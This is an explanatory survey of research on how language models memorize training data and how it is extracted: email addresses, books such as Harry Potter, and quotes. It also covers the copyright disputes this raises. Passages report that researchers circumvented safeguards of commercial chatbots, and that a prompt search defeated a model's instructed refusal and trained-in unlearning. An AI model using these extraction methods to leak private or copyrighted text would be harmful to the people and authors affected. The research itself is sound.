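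Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that additional correct context never makes the model less likely to restore the remaining tokens. Under this assumption, filling in the tokens in the same order but in smaller steps can't lower the probability of exact recovery. In experiments with a diffusion model of 1.1 billion parameters, recovery became more frequent as the number of steps increased.

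They also compared diffusion models with a left-to-right model. They trained each model further on the Enron emails and prompted it with the 100 tokens before an email address. The table shows how many of 3,000 prompts gave at least a 50% chance of recovering the exact address within 10,000 tries.

| Model | All blanks in one step | One token per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion parameters | 0 | 16 |
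| Diffusion (LLaDA), 8 billion parameters | 9 | 179 |
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion parameters | not applicable | 213 |

For LLaDA, the number of recoverable addresses rose from 9 to 179 although its weights stayed the same.

The diffusion model revealed far fewer addresses than the left-to-right model of the same size trained on the same data. Luo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from the training task, since left-to-right models learn by continuing text from its beginning, while diffusion models learn by filling random gaps. The comparison also used only prefixes, so it doesn't show how many addresses the diffusion models would have restored if the prompts had included the text after each address.

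## Books in Llama 3.1: how probable recovery is

The usual prefix test uses one greedy output per passage, and its yes-or-no result can depend on a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its output with the next 50. The model's first choice was correct for the first 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was its second choice, so greedy decoding took a different one and the output diverged from the passage. With the correct 37th token, greedy decoding would have reproduced the remaining 13 tokens.

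When a program instead samples each token from the 40 most probable, it produces the exact suffix 16.2% of the time. The true suffix is also more probable as a whole than the greedy output. Greedy decoding can miss a more probable text because it picks each token without checking what could follow.

### At least one success in n tries

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with two numbers, n and p. A training text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if prompting the model n times with the true prefix has a probability of at least p of producing the exact suffix at least once. The older test is the special case where n and p are both 1. Luo and colleagues applied a test of the same form to diffusion models.

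Let q be the generation probability of the suffix, meaning its chance of appearing in one try. A try fails with probability 1 − q. The tries are independent, because the weights don't change between them, so all n fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

Requiring this to be at least p and solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

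Suppose q is 0.01 and someone wants a 95% chance of at least one success. Then log 0.05 / log 0.99 is about 298.1, so they need 299 tries. The first success takes 100 tries on average, but someone who stops at 100 has a 37% chance of having had no success.

| Generation probability q | Average tries until the first success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 16.2% | about 6 | 17 |
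| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. One success in thousands of tries may be enough for a thief who can test credit card numbers elsewhere, while even frequent extraction of a common phrase may be harmless. A company that limits how often each user can query its model could set n to that limit.

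### Computing q from the weights

A researcher who has the weights can compute q by running the model once over the prefix and true suffix, without sending 299 prompts. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the true text replaces the model's own output.

The calculation has to follow the same decoding rule as the attempts. For top-k sampling with k = 40, the researcher checks at each position whether the true token is among the 40 most probable. If it is, they divide its probability by the total probability of those 40. If it isn't, its probability is zero, which makes q zero however probable the other 49 tokens are.

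Hayes and colleagues checked the shortcut by generating 1,000 outputs with Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The exact suffixes appeared about as often as the formula predicted.

They then measured 10,000 Enron emails from The Pile. Greedy decoding reproduced the suffixes of 1.3% of the emails with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, top-k sampling would reproduce 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively, but these figures include emails that would take more tries than any realistic attacker would make.

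The greedy test can also overstate the risk when a user makes only a few tries. If a text counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 tries per email to approach its greedy rate, and more than 169 if the threshold is 99.9%. When software samples its outputs, users may therefore see less copying than the greedy test predicts if they ask once, and more if they ask hundreds of times.

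The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but for a given p, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries.

Given enough tries, a model will also produce some text that was not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on, taken from a dataset for testing spam filters. Practically none of the emails had even a 10% chance of being reproduced within 50,000 tries.

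### A window that moves through a book

Extraction rates for a whole training set can hide large differences between works, and copyright cases concern particular works. Cooper and colleagues therefore measured q throughout individual books. They took the first 100 tokens of a book, split them into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, and computed q by teacher forcing. They repeated this every ten characters until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with 270,870 characters, gives about 27,000 of these 100-token windows.

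A suffix counted as extracted if q was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token. In books published after Llama 3.1 was trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached this threshold.

The main measure is coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix. This measure is generous because a 50-token suffix is roughly 200 characters long and the windows start ten characters apart, so each character lies in about 20 suffixes and counts if any one of them is extracted. The model also gets 50 tokens of the true text before every suffix. High coverage therefore means that someone who has the book could get it back from the model in pieces.

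The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that Meta used to train its Llama models. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 books at random and chose another 100 deliberately, including popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. The table shows coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued.

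| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

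All three models trained on both books. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 96.3% of *Harry Potter* and almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet it had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. Cooper and colleagues reported in the first version of the study, in April 2025, that this model memorized both novels almost entirely.

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. For both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, coverage was below 2% for most books, although it exceeded 10% for many others. The proportion of memorized books in this sample doesn't generalize to Books3 as a whole, because Cooper and colleagues chose some titles for their popularity, expecting the models to have memorized more of them.

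A low result can also depend on prefix length. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But some stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the threshold at every prefix length.

Models of similar size can differ greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has disclosed whether it used Books3, so their models may have been trained on fewer copies of the book. But the Llama models were all trained on Books3, and among those of similar size, the newer ones usually memorized more. Memorization therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as on which books are in its training data.

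### A whole novel from six tokens

Since every window starts with text from the book, high coverage doesn't prove that anyone could generate the book from beginning to end. Cooper and colleagues tested this by trying to generate *Harry Potter* with Llama 3.1 70B, using beam search instead of sampling.

Beam search works on several partial continuations at once. At each step, it extends all of them by one token and keeps only the most probable results, in this case eight. It can therefore keep a correct token that ranks second in probability, which greedy decoding would discard. It makes no random choices, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

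The procedure had four steps:

1. The program gave the model a marker for the start of a text, followed by the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", which is six tokens.
2. It generated 50 tokens with beam search and added them to the prompt.
3. It repeated this, dropping the oldest tokens once the prompt reached 3,000. From then on, the prompt contained only text that the model had generated.
4. When the model signalled the end of the text, as it tended to do after each chapter, the program replaced the signal with the heading of the next chapter, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

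The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. The program never corrected the output against the real book, so a serious mistake could have made everything after it wrong. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) adds that the model used American spelling, while the copy in Books3 uses British spelling. This suggests that the model learned the novel at least partly from other copies.

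With the same code and only the first sentence of *1984*, they generated hundreds of pages of that novel almost word for word. Given the first few sentences of *Sandman Slim*, the model instead wrote a new story, although it correctly named the narrator, whose name was not in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues don't present *Harry Potter*, an extreme case, as typical of the books they tested.

The number of tries needed to extract a suffix depends on the decoding rule as well as on the weights. With sampling, a suffix with a q of 0.1% takes 1,000 tries on average, but beam search may find it on the first try if every other continuation is even less probable.

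### Near-verbatim recovery

An output that differs from the original only by an extra space fails an exact test. Earlier researchers could easily check whether one greedy output was close to the original, but computing the total probability of all close matches was much harder. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) introduced a practical way to estimate that probability.

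Edit distance measures the difference between two texts as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. In the main experiments, a 50-token output counts as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the true suffix. The near-verbatim probability is the sum of the generation probabilities of all such outputs.

There are too many near-verbatim texts to add up their probabilities one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two of the 50 tokens already gives more than a trillion possible texts. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate for a passage with a near-verbatim probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 outputs.

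Instead, the 2026 method uses beam search to find the outputs that contribute most:

1. At each step, the program extends its 20 most probable partial outputs by each of the 40 tokens that top-k sampling allows, then keeps the best 20 of the results.
2. After the last step, it keeps all of the up to 800 complete outputs, along with their exact probabilities.
3. It discards those that are more than five edits from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

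The sum can't be too high, because each output on the list is different and its probability is exact. It may be too low, because the search can miss some close matches. The method takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

This works because an output with a high total probability must consist mostly of the most probable token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most 1/2, since the most probable token is at least as likely. Ten such tokens would limit the probability of the whole output to (1/2)^10, just under 0.1%. A 50-token output with a probability of at least 0.1% can therefore contain at most nine such tokens, so the search is likely to keep it.

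A passage from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much exact matching can leave out. Llama 1 13B generates the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%, the slightly different greedy output with 14.8%, and another close variant with 6.7%. These add up to 35.8%, and other variants found by the search bring the total to at least 71.6%.

For OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers published its training data, Cooper and colleagues measured what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages each test counts as extracted:

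| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The exact greedy test, which most researchers have used, found less than a quarter as many passages as the broadest test. All the tests found almost no passages in Wikipedia text from after the model's training, so the broadest test was not simply counting passages that any good model could guess.

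Exact matching missed more passages in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, the near-verbatim test found 76 passages that the exact test missed in Llama 2 7B, and 1,606 in Llama 2 70B. About 80% of those 1,606 had an exact probability of zero, because at least one token of the true text was not among the model's 40 most likely next tokens. In one case, the only difference was a space after a dash, and the near-verbatim probability was 77.7%. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the variants may come from different editions of the novel in the training data.

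Edit distance doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning. A stray space counts as one edit, and a wrong digit in a phone number may too. Five edits in 50 tokens hardly matter to someone who wants to read a novel, but a single wrong digit could make a phone number useless. A storage client can repair small errors with its error-correcting code, but ordinary text has no such added redundancy, so researchers have to decide how many errors to accept.

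### Books from commercial models

Teacher forcing requires next-token probabilities, which outsiders generally can't get for the models behind commercial chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, therefore tested four such models by prompting them. The researchers first asked each model to continue a short phrase from the beginning of a book. If the answer was similar enough to the real text, they repeatedly asked the model to go on. They had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

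The study measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it reports 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 95.8%, which PPC Land's *Stanford researchers extract entire copyrighted books from AI models* describes as the result of a single run.

These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each model, chose the ones that produced the most text, and extraction did not always succeed. A low score could mean that the model memorized little or that the commercial system's filters and refusals blocked the text. High scores are easier to interpret because the researchers supplied only a short opening, as in the experiment with Llama 3.1, so most of the recovered text must have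 come from the model.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

Copyright law gives the owner of a work control over copies of it. If a model's weights count as a copy of a book, the developer may have infringed copyright even if the model never outputs any of the book's text. In November 2025, courts in Germany and England reached opposite conclusions about whether weights can count as a copy.

The Munich court treated song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized as copies inside the models, and that ruling is under appeal. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images. Lemley and Cooper point out that the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The two rulings therefore might not reflect a disagreement about technical facts.

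No American court had ruled on this point when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed" in a form stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. The format doesn't matter, so a book stored as ones and zeros counts. But the lawmakers who wrote the statute had in mind computers that return the same file every time, and a language model may produce a book on one try and something else on the next.

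Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will ask how easy it is to get the work out. They distinguish three situations:

| How the work comes out | Example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably, after a short prompt | *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B | The model contains a copy |
| Only in occasional outputs, after hundreds or thousands of tries | Works with a low generation probability that beam search doesn't find | Probably no copy |
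| Not at all with current methods | *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B | No copy |

For the middle row, they argue from the outputs that aren't copies. If it takes 1,000 tries to get a passage, the model also produced 999 other texts, and nobody would claim that it had stored all of those in advance. A model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. The same reasoning suggests that the one infringing text also came into existence only when the model generated it, much as a word processor produces *Hamlet* only if someone types it in.

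Lemley and Cooper also give a reason to doubt this argument. Among 1,000 outputs, the memorized passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 while each of the other 999 has a probability of 1 in 100 million. Another 1,000 tries would then probably produce the passage again, along with 999 new texts. The passage clearly has a special status in the model, even if most tries don't produce it. Lemley and Cooper therefore accept that the model has memorized the passage in the technical sense, but still doubt that a court would find a fixed copy.

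Under a test based on ease of extraction, a better search method could turn a model that contained no copy into one that does, without changing its weights. For example, beam search can find in one try some passages that sampling finds once in 1,000 tries. Lemley and Cooper also cite a study in which fine-tuning a model on some books let researchers extract others from its original training data. They acknowledge that the legal answer may change as methods improve, and call their own prediction tentative.

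The stakes are high for developers who publish their weights. If Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download may create another one, and Cooper and colleagues counted 105,029 downloads from one website in May 2025 alone. US courts can award up to $150,000 per infringed work and order the destruction of infringing copies. A developer could still argue that the copy is fair use, an exception that American judges have so far applied to training itself. Lemley and Cooper consider it bad policy to treat open models more harshly than closed ones for this reason. (Lemley previously represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.)

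The differences between books also complicate class actions on behalf of all authors. A class action requires the authors to have enough in common, but the same model may contain nearly all of one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

Part of the dispute is about the word "contain". Hayes and colleagues, including Cooper, write that models "do not 'contain' bitwise or code-wise copies of their training data". Lemley and Cooper agree that a model has no separate file for each book, but argue that its weights can still store the information in a book. The two statements are compatible. Similarly, a server that holds only an encrypted file has no readable copy, but the client can still recover the file.

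A stronger objection is that extraction doesn't show storage at all. Lemley and Cooper attribute this view to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues. Haviv and colleagues argue that nobody can read a text directly from the weights, and that the prompts and the tester's prior knowledge contribute too much for the output to show what the weights contained. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which may carry information about what a person saw but needs a separate program to turn it into a recognizable image.

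Lemley and Cooper reply that the prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether training put it in the model. They also reject the comparison with brain scans, because the model under study generates the text itself and no second system reconstructs it. A decoding rule such as beam search only chooses among the model's own continuations, and the same rule can be applied to any book.

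A tester who picks the right output from 1,000 tries contributes about 10 bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. For books that a model could not have seen, such as later sequels in a series, Lemley and Cooper report probabilities of at most 10^−16 for a 50-token suffix. Finding one of those by luck would correspond to at least 53 bits. If a memorized suffix would otherwise have been about as hard to guess, roughly 43 or more of those bits came from training.

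The objection is stronger for whole books than for single passages. To recover a book in 50-token pieces, the tester has to supply the 50 tokens before each piece, which adds up to about half the book. They also have to recognize the correct output each time, which is difficult without already having the other half. But for *Harry Potter*, the tester supplied six tokens and some chapter headings, and the model generated the rest.

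## Prompts that already contain the text

A chatbot can reproduce a text perfectly without having memorized any of it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "Repeat after me", followed by the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The chatbot repeats the sentence, which was almost certainly in its training data, but the user supplied every word in the prompt.

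Prompts that already contain the text satisfy the 2023 definition of extractable memorization. The researchers who studied GPT-2 had noticed this problem in 2020. According to Cooper and colleagues, those researchers found no simple change to their definition that would solve it, so they disallowed such prompts. This rule excludes prompts that openly ask the model to repeat a text, but some prompts supply the text in ways that are harder to spot.

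Another solution is to run the same procedure on text the model has never seen. Cooper and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a chat model. They took the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and 3,000 from after the training cutoff, and asked the model to repeat each one exactly. It succeeded with 70.1% of the training texts and 70.6% of the others. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so the rates are indistinguishable. A researcher who tested only the training texts might have taken the 70.1% for memorization.

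### How much of a text a prompt can carry

A prompt written by someone who knows the text can contain information about it, and so serve as advice. A counting argument shows that advice by itself can achieve only a limited amount.

Suppose the text is a string of k random bits, so that all 2^k possible strings are equally likely. Someone who has seen the string writes a bits of advice, and an extractor has to work out the string from the advice without consulting the model. There are 2^a possible pieces of advice, and the extractor outputs one string for each, so it can output at most 2^a different strings in total. It succeeds only if the real one is among them. The probability of this is at most

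2^a / 2^k = 2^(a − k)

Randomness doesn't help the extractor, because the bound holds for every outcome of its coin flips. For example, an extractor given 20 bits of advice about a 30-bit string succeeds with probability at most 1/1,024.

To apply this to prompts, we convert tokens to bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry about 15 bits, since 2^15 is 32,768. A nine-digit canary has a billion possible values. A one-token prompt can distinguish only 32,000 of them, so it leads to the right number at most once in 31,250 tries. Two tokens allow 1.024 billion combinations, enough to give every nine-digit number its own prompt.

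The bound also applies to a language model that never trained on the string, because such a model is a fixed procedure for turning prompts into outputs. If a one-token prompt makes a model output the canary, the model very probably has information about it. But if someone who knows the canary finds a two-token prompt that works, the counting argument no longer rules out that all the information came from the prompt.

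This limit on capacity doesn't show that such a prompt exists, let alone that anyone could find one. A model might answer nearly all two-token prompts with ordinary English, in which case most nine-digit numbers would have no two-token prompt that produces them.

Extractors in proofs of retrievability sometimes get advice too. In one of the schemes that Dodis and colleagues analyze, the client keeps about 28 bytes for a secret hash of a 1-gigabyte file. The extractor therefore gets at most 224 bits of advice on a file of 8 billion bits, so nearly all the information in the recovered file must come from the server.

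### Adversarial compression

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, propose a definition that takes the length of the prompt into account. A training text counts as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. They measure this with the adversarial compression ratio:

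ratio = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it)

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" reports a four-token prompt that produces the 12-token line "To be or not to be, that is the question", which gives a ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens of 3. In most of the paper's experiments, a text counts as memorized if this ratio is above 1. The paper argues that when the prompt has fewer tokens than the output, the weights must somehow store the text.

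Nobody can try every possible prompt, so they use an approximate search:

1. The program starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the target text more probable.
2. If the resulting prompt produces the text, the program tries again with one token fewer.
3. If it fails after a set number of steps, the program tries again with five tokens more.
4. The program stops when it reaches a length that it has already ruled out or already solved.

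The search can miss a shorter prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. For the smaller models, the search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics processor.

Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted a test that developers couldn't pass just by hiding what a model has memorized. They told the chat version of Llama 2 not to give famous quotes, and it refused an ordinary request for one. Their prompt search still found short prompts that produced all five quotes they tried. They also fine-tuned a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors and then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of forgetting, the model couldn't complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but many still had a compression ratio above 1, meaning that a prompt shorter than the answer could produce it.

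To check their definition, they tried the search on Pythia 1.4B with several kinds of text. The model could not have memorized the random strings or the news sentences, but its training data repeats many famous quotes, so a useful test should count many of those as memorized.

| Text | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|
| Random strings of 3 to 17 tokens | 0% |
| Associated Press sentences from after the model's training | 0% |
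| Famous quotes | 47% |
| The same quotes, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 11% |

The result for random strings was almost certain in advance. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 32,000 times as many strings of n tokens as there are shorter prompts. Each prompt produces only one output under greedy decoding, so at most about one random string in 32,000 can have a shorter prompt that produces it, however good the search is.

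The news sentences are a harder test because ordinary English is much more predictable than random tokens, so each token contains less information. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, a 20-token sentence contains about 80 bits, and six prompt tokens could carry 90. The counting argument therefore does not rule out short prompts for such sentences, even if the model has never seen them, but the search found none.

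The paraphrases are less reassuring because 11% of them passed the test, although most were probably not in the training data. Some may have kept long stretches of the original quotes, which would explain part of this. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop from 47% for the original quotes as a sign that their test measures memorization of exact wording.

They also acknowledge that some short prompts lead to long outputs for another reason. A chat model can respond to "count from 1 to 1000" with thousands of tokens that it generates by following a rule. They exclude these cases because they are mainly interested in creative works.

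### A famous line and an unseen remark

Cooper and colleagues tried the search on Llama 2 13B with two sports quotes. The first was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The second came from the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training cutoff. He said, roughly, that it is fine to imagine the worst as long as you then do something about it. In both cases, the search found a prompt shorter than the quote.

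| | Gretzky | Brunson |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the quote | 17 tokens | 23 tokens |
| Length of the prompt | 14 tokens | 22 tokens |
| Ratio | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| Words from the quote in the prompt | none | about 10 of 19 |

The Brunson result shows that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization, because the model can't have memorized a remark that nobody had made when it was trained. Cooper and colleagues emphasize that the result does not show that Llama 2 13B failed to memorize the Gretzky line. One remark can't show how often the method gives false positives. The news sentences in the 2024 tests never passed, so such errors may be rare, and a threshold slightly above 1 would have excluded this one.

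Cooper and colleagues also used a different condition for success from the one in the 2024 definition. The published code for the search checks whether each token of the target ranks first when the model receives all the correct tokens before it, rather than checking what the model generates. In theory this test is equivalent to greedy decoding, but small numerical differences can change the result when two tokens are almost equally probable. In 11 of their 16 runs, the code reported success with a prompt that didn't produce the target. They don't claim that this error affected the 2024 results.

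They instead required a geometric mean probability of at least 90% per token. For a 23-token remark, this guarantees that sampling produces the whole remark at least about 9% of the time (0.9^23 ≈ 0.09), but not that greedy decoding produces it. The Brunson prompt is therefore not strictly a counterexample to the written definition, though it still gave a surprisingly high probability to a remark the model had not been trained on.

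A prompt can encode a text that has more tokens than it does, because the search may use any token in the vocabulary, including fragments that would never appear together in normal writing. At about 15 bits per token, a 22-token prompt can carry about 330 bits, while the remark has only 92 if it contains 4 bits per token. By the same estimate, the Gretzky prompt could carry 210 bits for a line of 68. For the counting argument alone to show memorization, the ratio of target tokens to prompt tokens would have to be above 15/4, or 3.75. Real searches probably use only a small part of this capacity, but nobody can tell how much without trying them on unseen text. Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal test.

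They also suggest a penalty for prompts that reuse words from the target. If o is the number of reused words and λ the penalty for each, the ratio becomes

(tokens in the text) / (tokens in the prompt + λ × o)

With ten reused words, a penalty of 0.1 per word would lower the Brunson ratio to 23/23 = 1, so the remark would no longer count as memorized. The Gretzky ratio would stay at 1.21. They have not validated this formula, and it wouldn't catch a prompt that suggests the right words without containing them.

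### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Summaries are a more natural way to give a model part of a text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from plot summaries alone. Cooper, who led the experiments on books in Llama 3.1, disputes this figure. He writes that he made his objections public because current and prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the study in copyright lawsuits.

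Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand summaries of book passages into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books they had left out of the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o had written the summaries, which described events in their original order and were about half as long as the 300-to-500-word passages. The models produced 100 outputs for each summary. In total, the study covered 81 books by 47 authors.

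The main measure is the share of a book's words that the outputs cover. A word counts as covered if at least one output, for any passage in the book, contains it in a run of five or more words that match the book. Liu and colleagues remove any stretch of five words that also appears in the prompt, to avoid counting text that the model copied from the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% on this measure. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author, the three models averaged 35.2%. When fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, they averaged 48.5% on books by 32 other authors. The text of those books can't have come from the fine-tuning data, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized it earlier and that fine-tuning made it accessible.

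Cooper first objects that five words are far fewer than the usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The software also counts a word like "don't" as two, so some five-word matches contain fewer than five words.

A simple calculation shows how much the length matters. Suppose a summary narrows the choice at each word to two equally likely options, one of which is the word in the book. The model then reproduces a given run of five words once in 32 tries. Over 100 outputs, the chance that it does so at least once is

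1 − (31/32)^100 ≈ 96%

A model that had memorized nothing could therefore cover nearly the whole book. Its chance of matching a given run of 37 words in a single try would be about 1 in 137 billion. Real summaries don't narrow the choice so evenly, but the example shows why pooling 100 outputs makes short matches hard to interpret.

The second objection is that summaries give away much of the wording. In Cooper's made-up example, a book contains the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo who decides, with his companion Sam, to go down to the marsh. A good model could easily produce the book's eight words from this summary. The filter would not remove the match, because the summary never has five of those words in a row. By Liu and colleagues' own measurements, the average summary contains about 20% of the passage's content words and 57%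 of its names.

Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would be a good way to measure both effects. The models can't have memorized those books, so any coverage would be a false positive. Cooper criticizes the study for not doing this. An earlier study of books in commercial models included such a control. According to The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*, that study counted only blocks of at least 100 words, and none of its four models could continue a novel from July 2025.

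Liu and colleagues did vary the fine-tuning data. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as copyrighted books, while synthetic stories produced what they call "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that GPT-4o still covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale* after training on synthetic stories, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, although its longest match stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% coverage counts as almost no extraction here, the same figure in another experiment can't show that a model has memorized a fifth of a book. He also suggests that training on real novels might just make a model better at turning a summary into the wording novels use.

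Liu and colleagues do not appear to have answered Cooper directly. A revised version of their paper doesn't cite his note, but it includes two checks that bear on his objections.

In one, they compared the outputs for one book with the text of an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11.1%. This is well below the averages for the right books, so chance matches between unrelated texts can't explain most of the coverage. But it is higher than the 7.4% that GPT-4o scored with summaries of the right book before fine-tuning, which fits Cooper's suggestion about novel-like wording. The comparison also leaves out the effect he was most worried about, since a summary of one book doesn't reveal the wording of another. The false coverage could therefore be well above 11%.

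In the other check, they tested whether summaries that share more wording with their passages lead to longer matches. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.09. This makes it unlikely that leaked wording explains the long matches. But the check used only the longest match for each passage, so it doesn't show how many of the five-word matches came from the summaries.

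Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. The longest had more than 460 words in a single output, compared with 26 for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. No plot summary could determine the exact wording of a passage that long. The models also often reproduced a different passage from the one summarized, in 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. Leaked wording is unlikely to explain these matches unless the two passages share a lot of text.

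The long matches show that the models had memorized substantial passages, but not that they had memorized 85–90% of any book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues report coverage between 20% and 51% even though no output matched its own passage for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper says that without knowing how much of the coverage in the other cases comes from long matches, he can't tell whether the headline claims are exaggerated or mostly wrong.

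The dispute also concerns whether anyone would use such a model instead of buying the book, which can matter for fair use. Liu and colleagues suggest that the outputs could substitute for the originals and users could get them "with little effort". Cooper replies that someone needs the book to write the summaries, pick the matching fragments out of 100 times as much text, and put them in order. He estimates that generating the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book.

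## Predictable text and the comparison with unseen documents

A model can produce a text it never saw, even when the prompt doesn't reveal it, because some texts are easy to predict. For example, any competent model continues "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" with "Thursday". Two studies from 2025 show that models can complete much longer texts they weren't trained on, and both raise doubts about what a completed text proves.

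### Texts that a model completes after their removal

To find out whether a model must see a text in order to complete it, researchers can take the text out of the training data and train the model again. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this in four steps:

1. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
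2. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these 50-token texts.
3. They deleted every exact copy of the completed texts, which removed about 0.05% of the training data.
4. They trained a new model of the same size on what was left and gave it the same prompts.

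The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted texts word for word. The researchers then applied a stricter filter, deleting any 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the texts. This removed about 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the texts. None of the completed texts was in the training data in its exact form, so a word-for-word completion does not prove that a model was trained on that exact text.

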